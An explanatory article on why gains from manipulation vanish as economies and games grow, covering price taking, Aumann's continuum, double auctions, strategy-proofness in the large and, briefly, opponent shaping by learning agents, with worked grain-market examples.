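# Vanishing individual manipulation incentives in large economies and large games

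## What manipulation is and how the size of the population enters

In economics and game theory, manipulation means acting untruthfully, or not acting as a price taker, in order to gain. A bidder who understates what a bond is worth to her manipulates an auction. A family that ranks a safe school above the one it really prefers manipulates a school-assignment procedure. Since the 1970s, economists have proved a series of results showing that, under certain conditions, the gain from manipulation shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. These results support the common assumption that people in a large market take prices as given. They also bear on the newer question of whether a learning agent can still steer how others learn when there are very many of them.

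Suppose a farmer is the only seller of grain in a valley. Buyers pay 24 dollars a tonne, less one dollar for every tonne on sale, and bringing *q* tonnes to market costs the farmer *q*²/2 dollars. If he treated the price as beyond his control, he would sell 12 tonnes at 12 dollars each, where the last tonne just covers its cost, and make a profit of 72 dollars. If he holds back four of those tonnes, the other eight sell for 16 dollars each and his profit rises to 96 dollars. Safra (1983), in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, describes this kind of manipulation as quite common, since farmers sometimes benefit from holding back or even destroying part of their crops.

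If the valley grows to *n* farmers, each with the same costs and each bringing a set of buyers just like the first, the price is 24 dollars minus the average number of tonnes that a farmer sells. When the others each sell 12 tonnes, a farmer maximizes his profit by selling 12/(*n* + 2) tonnes less than they do. He then earns 72/(*n*(*n* + 2)) dollars more than if he also sold 12 tonnes.

| Farmers | Tonnes held back | Price (dollars) | Gain (dollars) |
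|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16.00 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 12.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 12.001 | 0.007 |

The general question is how the gain from manipulation changes as more participants join, both in markets and in settings without prices.

### Equilibria, mechanisms and reports

In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. Ten farmers who each sell 12 tonnes are not in Nash equilibrium, since any one of them could gain 60 cents by deviating. They are in an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon equilibrium, with epsilon equal to 60 cents, because no one can gain more than that by deviating alone. With a hundred farmers, the same behaviour is an epsilon equilibrium for an epsilon of less than one cent. Many results on large markets likewise put a bound on the gain from deviating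 without eliminating it.

The farmer picks a quantity, but in other settings people send messages, and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Leonid Hurwicz, whose work began the theory of mechanism design, defined a mechanism as a communication system of this kind, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). In a direct mechanism, the message is a report of one's private information, such as one's willingness to pay, and no one is obliged to tell the truth. A misreport is any report other than the true one.

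The revelation principle limits how much generality is lost by considering only direct mechanisms. For any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcome when participants report truthfully. The designer builds each participant's equilibrium strategy into the rule, so a participant who reports her true type gets what she would have got by playing that strategy herself.

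A mechanism is strategy-proof if, in a market of any size, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. Azevedo and Budish (2017) point out in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* that a mechanism fails this standard if just one participant, in just one configuration of preferences, can gain even slightly by lying.

A price taker chooses as if her own action had no effect on prices. In mechanisms without prices, the empirical distribution plays the role of prices. It is the share of the population reporting each type or choosing each action. In an anonymous mechanism, a person's outcome depends only on her own report and this distribution, so treating the distribution as given is a more general form of price taking. Each person's report has a weight of 1/*n* in the distribution, where *n* is the size of the population.

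### Why exact truthfulness is too much to ask

Large numbers matter because good mechanisms cannot be strategy-proof at every size. Hurwicz showed this in 1972 for exchange economies, in which a finite number of people trade goods they already own. The classical ideal for such an economy is the Walrasian outcome, in which each person buys and sells what she most wants at the given prices, and those prices make total demand equal total supply. Hurwicz proved that a consumer can misstate her preferences and be better off at the Walrasian outcome that results.

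The problem extends beyond the Walrasian rule. By Hurwicz's theorem, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, no strategy-proof mechanism that leaves every participant at least as well off as not taking part can produce Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can be helped without hurting someone else. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this conflict between strategy-proofness and Pareto optimality to exchange economies with any number of consumers and goods. They also showed that every continuous mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy fails to produce Pareto-optimal outcomes on an open and dense set of preference profiles, so every profile has a failing one arbitrarily close to it.

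Adding people does not help as long as truthfulness has to be exact. Jackson and Barbera (1995) worked out which rules for exchange economies are strategy-proof, under side conditions such as treating agents alike. These rules let people trade only in a finite number of proportions fixed beforehand (so many apples for a pear, say), and the number of proportions grows only in step with the number of agents. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, repeat the intuition that people would misstate the amounts they want to trade if those amounts could set the terms of trade. The terms therefore cannot depend on those amounts, and the result stays inefficient even in the limit as the economy grows.

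The alternative is to keep the Walrasian rule, accept that it is not strategy-proof, and ask how much anyone can gain by manipulating it. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that under stated conditions this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. The rule may therefore be worth using in a large economy for its efficiency, even though it is still not strictly strategy-proof.

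### Influence and adaptation

A lie can pay in two ways, and only one of them depends on the size of the population. Suppose that an agent's true type is *t* and she reports *t′*. Write *m* for the distribution of reports when she is truthful and *m′* for the distribution after her lie. Let *u*(*r*, *m*) be the utility, by her true preferences, of what a person who reports *r* receives when the distribution is *m*. Then her gain is

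*u*(*t′*, *m′*) − *u*(*t*, *m*) = [*u*(*t′*, *m*) − *u*(*t*, *m*)] + [*u*(*t′*, *m′*) − *u*(*t′*, *m*)].

The first bracket is adaptation, what she gains from a different report with the aggregate held fixed. The second is influence, what she gains because her report shifts the aggregate. Azevedo and Budish use this split to prove that, for a broad class of mechanisms, truth-telling is nearly optimal in a large market. Unlike the gain from adaptation, the gain from influence becomes negligible as the market grows, provided the agent knows at most the probabilities of others' reports and not the reports themselves.

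Their example is the sale of government bonds. In a uniform-price auction all winners pay the same market-clearing price, while in a pay-as-bid auction each winner pays her own bid. Suppose the clearing price is 90 dollars and a bidder values a bond at 100. Under pay-as-bid she should bid just above 90 instead of 100, since she wins the same bonds and saves nearly ten dollars on each. This saving doesn't depend on moving the price, so it is as large with a million bidders as with ten. In the uniform-price auction she pays only 90 even if she bids 100. She can gain from lying only by pushing the clearing price down, for instance by asking for fewer bonds than she wants, which is the farmer's manoeuvre from the buyer's side. That works only when she is pivotal, meaning that her own bid changes the price given what the others bid, and she can seldom count on being pivotal in a large auction.

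With public goods, the loss of influence makes matters worse. A villager who must report what a drainage scheme is worth to him, and pay accordingly, has a reason to understate. In a small village, understating could stop the scheme, but in a large one his report hardly affects the decision and understating still lowers his bill. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a theorem by Mailath and Postlewaite showing that when a project needs voluntary and unanimous consent, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the number of agents increases. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make them all better off.

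### Learning agents and opponent shaping

The distinction also applies to agents that learn. After each round of play, a naive learner shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that would raise its payoff if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, so it adapts to the others without trying to influence them. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how other learning agents will update theirs ("opponent" covers any other agent, partners included). A standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two naive learners typically end up defecting. A shaper profits by influencing what the other player learns. For instance, it can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so that the other's attempts to raise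 its own payoff lead it towards cooperation. A shaper can also steer the other into a strategy that it then exploits.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, sort the methods into two families. The first puts the other agent's learning rule inside the shaper's own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had the shaper maximise *V*¹(*θ*¹, *θ*² + Δ*θ*²) in place of *V*¹(*θ*¹, *θ*²), where *V*¹ is the shaper's expected return, *θ*¹ and *θ*² are the parameters of the two strategies, and Δ*θ*² is the single step that a naive opponent is about to take. That step depends on *θ*¹, so the shaper can differentiate through it, which adds a shaping term to its update. But the shaper has to know the other's learning rule, and it looks only a step or so ahead. The second family learns to shape by trial over many episodes.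 Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, set up a meta-game in which one move is a whole episode of the underlying game. The shaper picks a strategy for the episode, the others update by whatever rule they use, and the shaper gradually learns which choices bring the highest total return. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to a small language model, whose parameters changed only after five episodes of twenty rounds, while its opponent updated after every episode. Their games had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, which sums a shaping term over all the other agents and so can run with more than two players.

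### The gain, the misreport and the effect on the total

People often confuse three claims about large populations: that the gain from manipulation vanishes, that the misreport itself vanishes, and that one agent's effect on the total outcome vanishes. One of these claims can hold when another fails.

In some markets, as in the valley, the gain from misreporting and the size of the misreport both shrink as the market grows. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies *m* buyers and *m* sellers who trade at a price that equates their reported demand and supply. In every equilibrium, a trader misreports by an amount of order 1/*m* at most, and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/*m*². Doubling the number of traders therefore halves the bound on the misreport and cuts the bound on the inefficiency to a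 quarter.

But a vanishing gain does not by itself make people truthful. Someone who can gain almost nothing by lying may also lose almost nothing by it, and then she has little reason to choose either. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) discusses a game in which people announce demand functions and receive the Walrasian outcome for whatever they announced. In large economies agents usually gain little by deviating, but the Nash equilibrium outcome can be far from the true Walrasian one. Safra cites a result by William Thomson that in economies that start from two consumers and two goods, the set of Nash equilibrium allocations does not shrink when the economy is replicated by adding identical copies of everyone in it.

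Misreporting what one owns distorts outcomes less than misreporting what one likes. Safra proved that sufficiently large economies in which agents can misreport their endowments have equilibria very close to Walrasian ones, and that under regularity conditions the limits of such equilibria are also Walrasian. For misreported demand, *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994) obtains nearly competitive allocations by restricting what agents believe about one another's actions. Conclusions about outcomes require assumptions like these in addition to a small individual gain from manipulation.

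One agent's effect on the total can persist in a large population even when the effect on price vanishes. If every farmer in the valley is a price taker and one buyer takes an extra tonne whatever it costs, the price rises by 1/(2*n*) dollars, which soon becomes too small to notice as *n* grows. Each of the *n* farmers responds by selling 1/(2*n*) tonnes more, so total sales rise by half a tonne, whether the valley has ten farmers or ten million. The other buyers give up the remaining half. Trammell, in *Ethical Consumerism*, traces the disagreement about this effect to the choice of model. In a continuum economy, with infinitely many traders of zero weight each, one person's demand affects neither prices nor supply. If competition is instead the limit of ever larger finite populations, the effect on supply can survive. A buyer who only wants cheap grain can ignore this effect, but one who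 wants less grain grown, perhaps for the sake of the land, has as much reason to hold back in a huge market as in a small one.

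## Price taking in a continuum and in growing exchange economies

Economic theorists long assumed perfect competition, in which no individual affects prices, while using models with a finite number of participants, in which everyone affects prices a little. *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) removed this mismatch by modeling a market with infinitely many traders, as many as there are points on a line. Later work studied how fast the gain from manipulation falls as finite markets grow.

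### Aumann's continuum

Aumann labels the traders with the numbers from 0 to 1. Trader *t* starts with a bundle of goods *e*(*t*) and ends with a bundle *x*(*t*), and integrals replace sums over traders. Trade neither creates nor destroys goods, so the integral of *x* equals the integral of *e*. Changing a function at a single point doesn't change its integral, so if one trader asks for ten times as much grain, total demand and the price that balances it with supply stay exactly the same. She is therefore right to take the price as given. Aumann compares the continuum of traders to fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of finitely many particles.

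His theorem connects two ideas of what a market might settle on, competitive equilibrium and the core. Competitive equilibrium is another name for the Walrasian outcome and its prices. The core is the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by leaving the market and trading only among themselves. Its definition involves no prices and applies to any number of traders. Aumann proved that in the continuum the core and the set of competitive allocations coincide. In a finite market the core contains every competitive allocation and usually others too.

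One half of the proof, that no group can make all its members better off by leaving a competitive equilibrium, is short. Suppose a group could leave and give each member a bundle she likes better. At the equilibrium prices, that bundle must cost more than her endowment, or she would have bought it. Summed over the group, the new bundles cost more than the group's endowments. But the group has only its endowments to share out, so the two costs must be equal, which is a contradiction.

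For the other half, Aumann starts from an allocation in the core and looks for prices that support it. He collects all the trades that would make some trader better off, together with all their mixtures. If a mixture left goods over, small groups of traders who welcomed each trade in it could, in the right proportions, carry out the mixture among themselves, and the allocation would not be in the core. So no mixture leaves goods over, and a plane through the zero trade has all the mixtures on one side. The tilt of this plane gives the prices. The continuum matters because it allows the groups to have any relative sizes, which is impossible in a market of ten people.

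The assumptions about preferences are weak. Traders always want more of every good, their preferences are continuous, and every good is present in the market. Traders need not prefer mixtures to extremes (convexity) or even be able to rank every pair of bundles. A finite market without convex preferences may have no competitive equilibrium, but Aumann (1964), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that a continuum market always has one. The demanding assumption is that no single trader has positive weight. Aumann gives General Motors as an example of a participant that violates it, and suggests modeling such markets with a few large traders and a continuum of small ones.

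The theorem is false for every finite number of traders, so it gives no measure of how close a market of a hundred or a million traders comes to satisfying it. Debreu and Scarf had just proved a version for finite markets by fixing the number of types of trader and adding more and more identical traders of each type. Aumann objected that this requires far more traders than types, although real traders differ in what they own and what they like. But the replication approach does yield a rate of convergence. According to *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989), Debreu and Grodal showed in 1975 that when a well-behaved economy is copied *m* times, the distance from any core allocation to the nearest competitive one is at most of order 1/*m*.

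Satterthwaite and Williams add that these results about the core assume efficient trade in markets of every size and do not explain how prices form. The results are therefore of little use for analyzing a trader who lies to whoever sets the price.

### Strategy-proof in the limit only

No one can gain from such a lie in the continuum. Córdoba and Hammond consider smooth exchange economies, in which each person's demand changes smoothly with prices and wealth, and note that any Walrasian mechanism is strategy-proof with a continuum of agents. The distribution of reported preferences determines the prices, and one person's report has no effect on that distribution. Her budget is therefore the same whatever she reports, and the mechanism uses her report only to choose a bundle within it. A true report gets her the bundle she likes best. Her influence is exactly zero, and she has nothing to gain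 from adaptation.

The same reasoning makes many other mechanisms strategy-proof. Since no individual can change the distribution, the designer can choose the outcome for each distribution independently. A designer who knew the true distribution could even threaten a heavy penalty whenever the reported distribution differed from it, and truth-telling would be a dominant strategy. Córdoba and Hammond doubt that a designer could know the distribution when preferences are private. Strategy-proofness in the continuum is therefore weak evidence about how a mechanism will perform in a large but finite market.

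Jackson and Barbera's theorem covers strategy-proof rules that distribute exactly the goods available, leave nobody worse off than without trade, treat agents alike, and are non-bossy, meaning that no one can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. Such rules can allow trade only in a finite list of proportions. The list grows as agents join, but each new agent also adds dimensions to the set of possible allocations, so the permitted trades remain a few lines in a larger space. Efficient allocations are typically not near any of these lines. No sequence of strategy-proof finite mechanisms with these properties therefore converges to the Walrasian mechanism, even though the Walrasian mechanism is strategy-proof in the continuum.

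Córdoba and Hammond avoid the theorem by giving up equal treatment, non-bossiness and exact strategy-proofness. They set one person aside as a balancing agent and divide the others into two groups of roughly equal size. Each group faces a budget constraint that depends only on the other group's reports, so no one in either group can improve her own terms of trade by lying. The two groups' trades will not balance exactly, and the balancing agent takes up the difference. Small fees, which rise with the square of the amount traded, make it likely that she is left with extra goods rather than a shortfall. As the economy grows, the outcome approaches the Walrasian one for everybody but her, and the probability that someone can profit from a lie when the others are truthful goes to zero. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that no exactly strategy-proof mechanism can do this for general preferences.

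### One trader against truthful others

In Postlewaite and Roberts's model, every consumer announces how much she would buy or sell at each price. A price then clears the market, and everyone trades the amount she announced for that price. The question is how much one consumer can gain by announcing a false demand when all the others announce their true ones.

Let *Z*(*p*) be the other consumers' excess demand at prices *p*, meaning what they want to buy minus what they want to sell. The market clears only if the deviating consumer's trade is −*Z*(*p*), so she cannot choose her trade and the price separately. By choosing her announcement, she can in effect pick any *p* at which she can carry out that trade.

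Each of the others pays for what she buys with what she sells, so at prices *p* the total value of their trades is zero. The value of the deviator's trade is then zero too, so her bundle lies on her budget line at prices *p*. Her utility is therefore at most *v*(*p*), the utility of the best bundle she could buy as a price taker at those prices. If truthful reports lead to prices *p*₀, telling the truth would have given her *v*(*p*₀). Her gain from deviating is at most *v*(*p*) − *v*(*p*₀), so she can gain only by changing prices.

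A trader's power to move the price is limited by what she owns, because she cannot sell more than her endowment and has to pay for her purchases out of it. As long as no price is close to zero, her trade cannot exceed some fixed size *K*, however many other traders there are. At the price she brings about, the others' total excess demand must offset her trade, so with *n* others their average excess demand is at most *K*/*n*. In a large economy, she can therefore only choose among prices at which the market nearly clears without her.

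As *n* grows, these prices approach prices that clear the limit economy exactly. It remains to check whether truthful reports would also have led to such prices. If the economy grows by replication, copying everyone leaves the set of clearing prices unchanged, so every price that she can approach by lying is already a clearing price when she is truthful. If it grows in some other way, Postlewaite and Roberts require that the economies converge to one at which equilibrium prices vary continuously. This means that a small change in the economy causes only a small change in the set of clearing prices, so each clearing price of the limit economy is close to a clearing price of any economy sufficiently near it.

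This continuity can fail. Suppose that grain sells by the kilo and that, when all are truthful, the total excess demand of *n* traders at a price of *p* dollars is

*n*(1 − *p*)(*p* − 2)² − 1 kilos.

The average excess demand tends to (1 − *p*)(*p* − 2)², which is zero at one dollar and at two dollars. At two dollars, it touches zero without crossing it. (Excess demand can rise with the price, as it does just below two dollars, when a higher price makes farmers richer and they keep more grain for themselves.) In the finite market there is always one kilo too many at two dollars, so the only clearing price is a little below one dollar. Suppose a farmer who has no use for grain herself brings five kilos. If she truthfully offers all five, she sells them for slightly less than five dollars in total. If she withholds one kilo, the surplus at two dollars disappears, and that price also clears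 the market. If the market settles there, she sells four kilos for eight dollars. She gains about three dollars, whether there are a hundred traders or a hundred million.

The case depends on which clearing price is selected, since one dollar still clears the market after she withholds the kilo. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, observes that Postlewaite and Roberts implicitly treat agents as optimists, who compare the best outcome that each report could bring. Under other selection rules, even replicating the economy may not remove the incentive to manipulate. If the same market has no surplus kilo and the rule selects the highest clearing price, everyone trades at two dollars. If a buyer then understates his demand by a few grams, two dollars no longer clears the market, and the price falls to about one dollar.

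Almost any small change to the limit economy breaks such examples, either by removing the point of contact at two dollars or by turning it into ordinary crossings. Satterthwaite and Williams therefore describe the result as one about generic economies. For a typical exchange economy, the gain does vanish when the others are truthful.

In his note *Price-Taking Behavior*, Johansen (1977) considered whether this justifies price taking. He argued that the different justifications in the literature complement one another, because a system of price takers is viable only if it withstands every kind of feasible deviation. Postlewaite and Roberts dealt with one person announcing a false demand, and the core deals with groups that leave to trade among themselves. Neither covers the case in which all the farmers in the valley form a cartel and keep trading with the buyers. If each of them holds back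 four tonnes, as the lone farmer did, each earns 24 dollars more, whether the valley has one farmer or a thousand. A larger market therefore does not reduce the joint gain, although a cartel is difficult to maintain because each member would like to sell more at the higher price.

### How fast the gain falls

We can also calculate exact rates for a single deviator in the valley. We write *a* for the price at which buyers stop buying (24 dollars so far), so the price is *P* = *a* − *Q*/*n* when the *n* farmers sell *Q* tonnes in total. With costs of *q*²/2, a price taker supplies *q* = *P*. If all farmers do this, each sells *a*/2 tonnes and makes a profit of *a*²/8.

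Now let one farmer choose *q* freely while the other *n* − 1 keep to their supply schedules. The price has to satisfy

*P* = *a* − [(*n* − 1)*P* + *q*]/*n*, which gives *P* = (*na* − *q*)/(2*n* − 1).

Her profit is *Pq* − *q*²/2. Setting its derivative to zero gives (*na* − 2*q*)/(2*n* − 1) = *q*, so her best quantity is *na*/(2*n* + 1). Her profit is then *n*²*a*²/(2(4*n*² − 1)), which exceeds the price-taking profit by a fraction 1/(4*n*² − 1). With *a* = 24, as before:

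| Farmers | Tonnes the deviator sells | Share withheld | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 11.43 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 11.94 | 0.50% | 0.0025% |

The share withheld is 1/(2*n* + 1), so it falls like 1/*n*, while the gain falls like 1/*n*². If she holds back a small amount *h*, the price rises by *h*/(2*n* − 1). She collects this increase on nearly all of her crop, so the benefit is proportional to *h*/*n*. The cost is the profit she forgoes on the withheld grain, which grows like *h*²/2 because a price taker makes almost no profit on her last tonne. Benefit and cost balance when *h* is of order 1/*n*, and both are then of order 1/*n*².

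When the others held their quantities fixed at 12 tonnes, her gain was 72/(*n*(*n* + 2)) dollars. Now it is 72/(4*n*² − 1) dollars, about a quarter as much when *n* is large, because the other farmers see the higher price and sell more, which undoes about half of the increase. So her gain depends on how strongly the others respond to the price as well as on how many of them there are.

In the valley, everyone knows everyone else's costs. Satterthwaite and Williams point out that Postlewaite and Roberts likewise do not treat preferences as private information, do not study equilibrium, and give no rate at which misreporting vanishes. Satterthwaite and Williams do all three for a simpler market. There are *m* sellers with one item each and *m* buyers who each want one. Each trader privately knows what the item is worth to him, a number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the others' values.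 Sellers submit offers and buyers submit bids, all at the same time. The price is the (*m* + 1)th smallest of these 2*m* numbers. Sellers who asked for less than the price trade with buyers who bid at least that much.

Suppose two sellers ask for 0.2 and 0.5 and two buyers bid 0.6 and 0.9. The price is the third-lowest of these numbers, 0.6, and both items change hands. If the first buyer had bid 0.51, he would have paid 0.51. If he had bid below 0.5, he would have lost the trade. Like the bidder in the uniform-price bond auction, a buyer can lower the price only when his own bid sets it, and then only as far as the next number down. As the market grows, the offers and bids between 0 and 1 lie closer together. The next number down is then usually close, so a buyer has little to gain by bidding lower and soon risks losing the trade.

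A seller in this auction trades only when her offer is strictly below the price, so her offer never sets the price at which she sells, and asking for her true value is a dominant strategy. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that in every equilibrium where sellers do so and all buyers use the same strategy, buyers underbid by at most an amount of order 1/*m*, for any distributions of values. In their numerical examples, traders realized almost all the gains from trade with as few as six on each side.

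Under other rules for choosing the price, both buyers and sellers have a reason to shade their reports. For such markets, Rustichini and colleagues bound the misreport by a term of order 1/*m* and the inefficiency by a term of order 1/*m*². They also compare the double auction with an alternative mechanism whose inefficiency is of order 1/*m* and so falls more slowly.

### When everyone manipulates a little

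If thousands of traders each pursue a small gain, the combined distortion could still be large. Whether this happens in the valley depends on what the traders announce.

Suppose first that buyers are truthful and that each farmer picks a quantity, taking the others' quantities as fixed. In the Nash equilibrium each farmer sells 24*n*/(2*n* + 1) tonnes, which is 12/(2*n* + 1) tonnes less than under price taking. The total withheld across the valley is 4 tonnes with one farmer, 5.7 with ten and 5.97 with a hundred. It never reaches 6 tonnes, although the crop grows without limit. The valley's total lost gains from trade fall from 16 dollars with one farmer to 3.27 dollars with ten and 36 cents with a hundred. As a share of all gains from trade, the loss is 1/(2*n* + 1)², which is of order 1/*n*², as in the double auction.

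The outcome can be very different when buyers manipulate too and everyone announces a whole schedule. Let there be one buyer for each farmer, who values the first tonne at 24 dollars and each further tonne at one dollar less, which produces the same total demand as before. At the competitive price of 12 dollars each pair would trade 12 tonnes. Now suppose that they announce the following schedules instead:

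- Each farmer offers 6 tonnes at a price of 12 dollars, and 1/(2*n* − 1) tonnes more for every dollar above that.
- Each buyer asks for 6 tonnes at a price of 12 dollars, and 1/(2*n* − 1) tonnes less for every dollar above that.

The market clears at 12 dollars, with 6 tonnes per pair. If a farmer wants to sell one tonne more, the other 2*n* − 1 traders must absorb it by buying more or selling less. Each adjusts by 1/(2*n* − 1) tonnes per dollar, so the price has to fall by one dollar. The price is therefore 18 − *q* when she sells *q* tonnes, however large the valley is. Her profit, *q*(18 − *q*) − *q*²/2, is highest at 6 tonnes, where it is 54 dollars. If she announced her true supply instead, she would sell 9 tonnes at 9 dollars and earn 40.50. The buyers are in the same position, so the schedules form a Nash equilibrium. A quarter of the possible gains from trade is lost, whatever the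 number of farmers.

This is consistent with Postlewaite and Roberts, who bounded the gain from lying when everyone else is truthful, because truthful traders respond to prices. In the equilibrium just described, each trader's schedule becomes less responsive as the population grows, so one person's effect on the price never shrinks. No one can gain by deviating, so no test based on the size of individual gains would rule this equilibrium out.

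Hurwicz had found the range of such equilibria for two traders and two goods, in a theorem that Thomson reports. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in which, at some price, each trader trades in the direction she wants and no more than she truly wants at that price. They form a lens-shaped region that contains the competitive outcome, the starting point at which nobody trades, and many outcomes in between, such as trading 6 tonnes at a price at which both sides want 12.

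The double auction has an extreme equilibrium of this kind. Satterthwaite and Williams mention in a footnote that if all buyers bid zero and all sellers ask for one, nobody trades and nobody can do better by changing only their own offer. They rule this out in their theorem by assuming that sellers use their dominant strategy of asking for their true value. Economists need some such assumption to show that large markets are efficient, and they have made it in several ways.

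*Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games* (1990) studies economies in which every agent can manipulate the demand he announces. It confirms that finite economies have a large set of equilibrium outcomes, and finds that the limit of equilibria along a sequence of economies need not be an equilibrium of the limit economy. Under smoothness and a regularity condition on average excess demand in the limit, the true Walrasian allocations of a sufficiently large economy are robust against manipulation. Regularity roughly requires average excess demand to change at a definite rate as the price moves away from equilibrium. The schedules in the valley would violate such a condition, since in the limit they do not respond to the price. The robustness result covers only the Walrasian allocations, so it does not by itself exclude inefficient equilibria in which everybody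 announces an unresponsive schedule.

Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, reach a stronger conclusion without assuming that people play an equilibrium. A consumer may report any demand function that, in some situation she finds plausible, does at least as well for her as her true demand. Jackson and Manelli give conditions under which all the resulting market-clearing prices and allocations come close to the true competitive equilibria as the economy grows. These conditions must exclude the valley's schedules, where a farmer can justify her report on the grounds that hardly anyone else responds to the price.

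Doing so takes only the modest assumption that each trader's responsiveness does not shrink away as more traders arrive. Suppose that, however large the valley is, every farmer and every buyer changes the quantity in his schedule by at least a tenth of a tonne for each dollar the price changes. With a hundred farmers, one trader can then move the price by at most about 5 cents for each tonne she adds or withholds. In an equilibrium like the one above, each pair would trade at least 11.4 of the efficient 12 tonnes, and with a thousand farmers at least 11.9.

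This also helps explain why lying about endowments does less harm than lying about preferences. In Safra's model everyone knows the others' preferences. A person can understate what she owns, but her announced demand still comes from her true preferences and so still responds to prices. Even so, his result on the limits of equilibria needs its regularity condition unless the announced endowments always lead to a single clearing price.

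Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, studied firms that sell identical goods and set their own prices. He showed that for any epsilon above zero, a large enough industry has an epsilon equilibrium, in which no firm can gain more than epsilon by changing its price. If epsilon is small enough, every epsilon equilibrium of a large industry is approximately competitive. The results depend on the model's assumptions about contingent demand, meaning how many customers are left for a firm that charges more than its rivals.

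## Strategy-proofness in the large

Price taking, as Postlewaite and Roberts studied it, requires prices, but many mechanisms have none. For example, a school board may assign children to schools by lottery, and a clearinghouse may match young doctors to hospitals. Azevedo and Budish's criterion, strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L), applies to these mechanisms. A mechanism is SP-L if, in a large market, truthful reporting is nearly optimal for a participant who may know how popular each report is but doesn't know what everyone else has reported.

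### The definition

Azevedo and Budish assume that the mechanism is anonymous and that there are finitely many types of person and finitely many outcomes. They also assume that each person's utility lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on her type and what she receives.

Suppose a participant reports *r* in a market of *n* people, and the other *n* − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution *m*. Let *φⁿ*(*r*, *m*) be the lottery over outcomes she faces. It weights the outcome she would receive against each possible list of the others' reports by the probability of that list. Economists call this lottery her interim allocation, because it describes her prospects when she knows her own type but not the others' reports. Its limit as *n* grows is *φ*^∞(*r*, *m*).

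A mechanism is SP-L if, for every distribution *m* that gives each type a positive probability (full support) and for all types *t* and *t′*,

*u*ₜ[*φ*^∞(*t*, *m*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[*φ*^∞(*t′*, *m*)],

where *u*ₜ is the utility of a person of type *t*. Equivalently, for every such *m* and every epsilon above zero, there is a market size beyond which no lie raises anyone's expected utility by more than epsilon. A mechanism that fails this test is manipulable in the large. (The limit need not exist. A mechanism could run a uniform-price auction when *n* is even and a pay-as-bid auction when *n* is odd. But Azevedo and Budish know of no mechanism in practical use without a limit.)

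SP-L lies between two older standards. The stricter one, asymptotic strategy-proofness, requires truth-telling to be nearly optimal in a large market against every possible list of the others' reports, however unlikely. The more lenient one, approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, requires this only against the distribution the reports actually come from, and assumes that everybody knows that distribution. Under SP-L, a participant can be wrong about the distribution and still lose almost nothing by telling the truth. She may profit from lying only if she knows more than the distribution, such as how many people have reported each type.

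The definition fixes the distribution of reports before letting the market grow, so the size at which a market counts as large may depend on the distribution. This guarantee does not rule out equilibria in which the distribution changes with *n*. In the inefficient equilibrium of the grain valley, for example, the traders announced schedules that became less responsive with every trader who joined.

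### The chance of being pivotal

The definition relies on the randomness of the other reports, which smooths out the effect of any single one. A majority vote shows how. Suppose that a town votes on whether to build a bridge, and that *n* other residents, an even number, each vote yes or no with equal probability. One more resident decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. The probability of this is

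C(*n*, *n*/2)/2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(π*n*)) ≈ 0.8/√*n*,

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose which half votes yes. The chance of being pivotal is therefore about 8% with 100 other voters and 0.8% with 10,000. An even race is the case most favourable to influence. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.6, the chance is about 1% with 100 of them and practically zero with 10,000.

Now suppose the town grows by replication, with exactly half of the other voters in favour at every size. The last voter is then always pivotal, even among ten million. Azevedo and Budish point out that Debreu and Scarf's replicated economies and Aumann's continuum grow in this deterministic way.

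The same probability governs what a bidder can gain in a uniform-price auction. Let one bidder value a bond at 100 dollars, and let *n* others value it at either 80 or 100 dollars with equal probability. Each bidder wants one bond, *n*/2 + 1 bonds are for sale, the winners all pay the lowest winning bid, and the others bid truthfully. Our bidder considers bidding 81 dollars:

- If more than *n*/2 of the others bid 100, she makes no profit whether she bids 100 or 81.
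- If fewer than *n*/2 of them do, she wins a bond for 80 dollars with either bid.
- If exactly *n*/2 of them do, a bid of 100 wins her a bond at 100 dollars, which leaves no profit. A bid of 81 wins the last bond at 81 dollars, for a profit of 19.

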